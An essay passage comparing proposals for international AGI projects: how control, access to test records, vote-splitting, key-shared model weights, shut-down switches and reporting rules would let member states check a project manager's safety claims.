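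| Design | Who runs the work? | Who sees the results? | Who can halt it? | Who checks the manager? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–1973 | COMSAT | All members have a right to technical data | Members with enough votes to block a decision | A committee on which COMSAT votes for the United States |
| Forethought | Companies under contract | Not specified | Founders, by vote or with shut-down switches | A board of member governments |
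| Hausenloy and colleagues | Staff of one facility | The staff; members get vetted results | Not specified, though there must be ways to abort training | Not specified |
| *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* | Appointed leaders | Members, for research findings | Not specified | Member states, in a form they would decide |
| Scher and colleagues | Developers in each country | The technical body, the United States and China | The technical body; the United States or China before a run | American and Chinese inspectors |

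The United States could have more power in MacAskill's project than its 52% of the shares suggests. The other founders would together own 15%, and countries that agree not to train frontier models would get 10%. Investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no vote. If companies bought all 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. It could then reach two thirds alone, and the only remaining restraint would be that six of the nine founders must consent. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out that requirement.

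Members could also start with a pilot project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which would run a pilot first and absorb the remaining projects later. Members could use the pilot to find out how openly the manager reports before they give up their own projects.

### Divided weights and shut-down switches

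MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the project once it had built AGI. He therefore proposes encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders, so that two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with his notes, suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing.

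The founders could encrypt the weights with a single key and divide the key among themselves. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random line that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x. It gives the first member the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two members can work out the line from their points and find the 7. One member has only one point, and a line through it could have any value at x = 0. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single point rules out no possible key.) For nine founders, the computer would use a curve that takes six points to determine, so any six founders could recover the key but five could not.

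Splitting the key among the founders protects a stored model better than one in use. The founders would have to unlock the weights before the model could be trained or run, and the manager might then copy them unless it used sealed processors. A founder also can't learn what the model can do from holding a piece of the key.

The founders' leaders would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept this. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. Two worried founders could then slow the project but probably not stop it.

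A founder that has a switch but no test records would have to act on suspicion. Suppose that each of the nine founders has a 2% chance per year of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, and that any one of them can shut the project down. The chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If two founders had to act together, the chance would fall to about 1%, but a founder that alone noticed a real danger could not stop the project. Giving founders the records could reduce false alarms while still letting each founder act alone.

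### Two members doubt the manager

Suppose the manager reports that a new model is safe to use internally, meaning that the project's staff could use it in their own research while nobody outside had access. C and E are not convinced, because the report describes only one short test.

In MacAskill's project, C and E would have no stated right to the test records, although Forethought's 2025 report considered giving founders full access to the technology. The vote would depend on whether using a model internally counts as a major decision. Deploying a model does, but the proposal does not mention internal use. If internal use is an ordinary decision, the United States can approve it alone. If it is a major one, the seven founders other than C and E are still enough to satisfy the founders' rule. C and E might do better in the weighted vote. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares and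 every share carried a vote, the United States and its six supporters would have about 63% and would need a little over 3% more from other countries.

The switches would be a last resort. The proposal does not say whether one founder could use them alone. If so, C could stop the model, but only by shutting down everything else in the same data centres.

In MAGIC, C and E would see only what the facility had cleared for them. A scientist from C who worked there might have the same doubts as C and E, but she could go to prison for telling her government. Members would check each other's enforcement of the ban on outside development, not the facility's claims. The proposal contains no voting rules. C and E could threaten to leave, but leaving would weaken the ban without making the model safer. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention a looser version with a small network of labs, each with its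 own scientific direction. This would suit C and E better, because a second lab could repeat the test.

The middle powers' partnership would be more open if it followed the blueprint's suggestion that research findings "could be regularly shared among members". But a paper on a new training method can't replace the record of a safety test. The blueprint also gives the leaders autonomy in running the project, so they might approve internal use before C and E had seen anything. C would be in a stronger position if the model ran at a facility in its own country, where its staff could read the logs.

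Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, much would depend on which countries C and E were. If C were China, its inspectors would have seen the code before training and could have refused to approve the run. If C were Canada, it could join a debate only if the United States and China invited it. They could give it the sensitive information it needed for the debate, and it could make its case but not vote.

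The technical body could also order a pause in training if it saw worrying behaviour, and ask for a copy of the finished model. It would have less control over a model already in use. Scher and colleagues focus on training and acknowledge that governments would need more invasive measures to control how people use finished models.

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for an American project contains some of what C and E lack. A board of technical experts could refuse to let the project train a new model or give an existing one wider permissions. Staff would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list, and whenever effective computing power (which accounts for more efficient methods) had grown by a set factor. If effective computing power grew tenfold in a year, a rule requiring a report at every doubling would produce three reports, while a rule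 requiring one at every sixfold increase would produce one.

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that carries critical intelligence to the American president. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. A joint project could send such warnings to every founder at once, but the manager should not control the channel. According to a 1979 description of CRITIC, any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it to its final destination. Staff who disagreed with the manager could also have someone argue their case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it.

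### Would wider access drive the leading state away?

MacAskill would reply that C and E should compare their position in the project with their position without it. He thinks the United States would refuse to join if it had less influence, and would probably dominate AI development anyway. The other founders would then have no votes or switches. He lists political feasibility as his first aim.

Security is another reason to restrict access. Each additional country with access gives spies another place to look for the weights. Hausenloy and colleagues add that safety research can be dangerous. For example, if MAGIC found a way to get the same performance from a smaller model, others could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful.

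These are good reasons to limit who holds the weights and training methods, but weaker reasons to keep test results from C and E or to turn away an evaluator both trust. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could read code and data at the training site but not take any data away.

Intelsat is mixed evidence on how much openness a leading state will accept. The United States was far ahead in satellite technology and under little pressure from its allies, yet it gave them free access to technical data because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. The United States depends on allies even more for AI, since chip factories currently have no substitute for machines made by a Dutch company. But AI has more important military uses than communications satellites had, so the United States might guard the data more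 closely.

Waiting for better terms would also be riskier than it was for Intelsat's members. They waited nine years, but a satellite system that favoured the Americans in the meantime was not a danger to them. MacAskill's draft treaty would allow the interim rules to last until five years after the development of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. By then, the project might have made the decisions on internal use that C and E most wanted to influence.

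### Would regulated companies be easier to check?

Some people would prefer governments to regulate several private companies that have shareholders in many countries. MacAskill accepts that a central project could lead to abuse of power and less innovation. He has also become more hesitant about his proposal since writing it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to get companies to make AI systems behave as intended.

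An advantage of having private companies build AI is that the regulator checking their claims does not own the model. In a joint project, the governments would be investors and would lose money if they found a serious fault. With several companies, a regulator could also compare models and ask why one company's results looked unusually good.

Foreign shareholders would add little to this. If a public fund in C owned 10% of a company in A, it would normally receive accounts and dividends and vote on directors, but it would not see safety tests. When buying the shares, C could negotiate for more, such as the right to appoint an evaluator. It could also bar the company from selling a model in C without showing its test records, but only A's government could regulate what the company did with the model internally.

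Competing companies would also have less time to deal with an objection. MacAskill's main reason for wanting a monopoly is that a project without close rivals could pause for a few months. That would be long enough for a second test in the dispute over internal use, if the rules gave C and E the right to ask for one.
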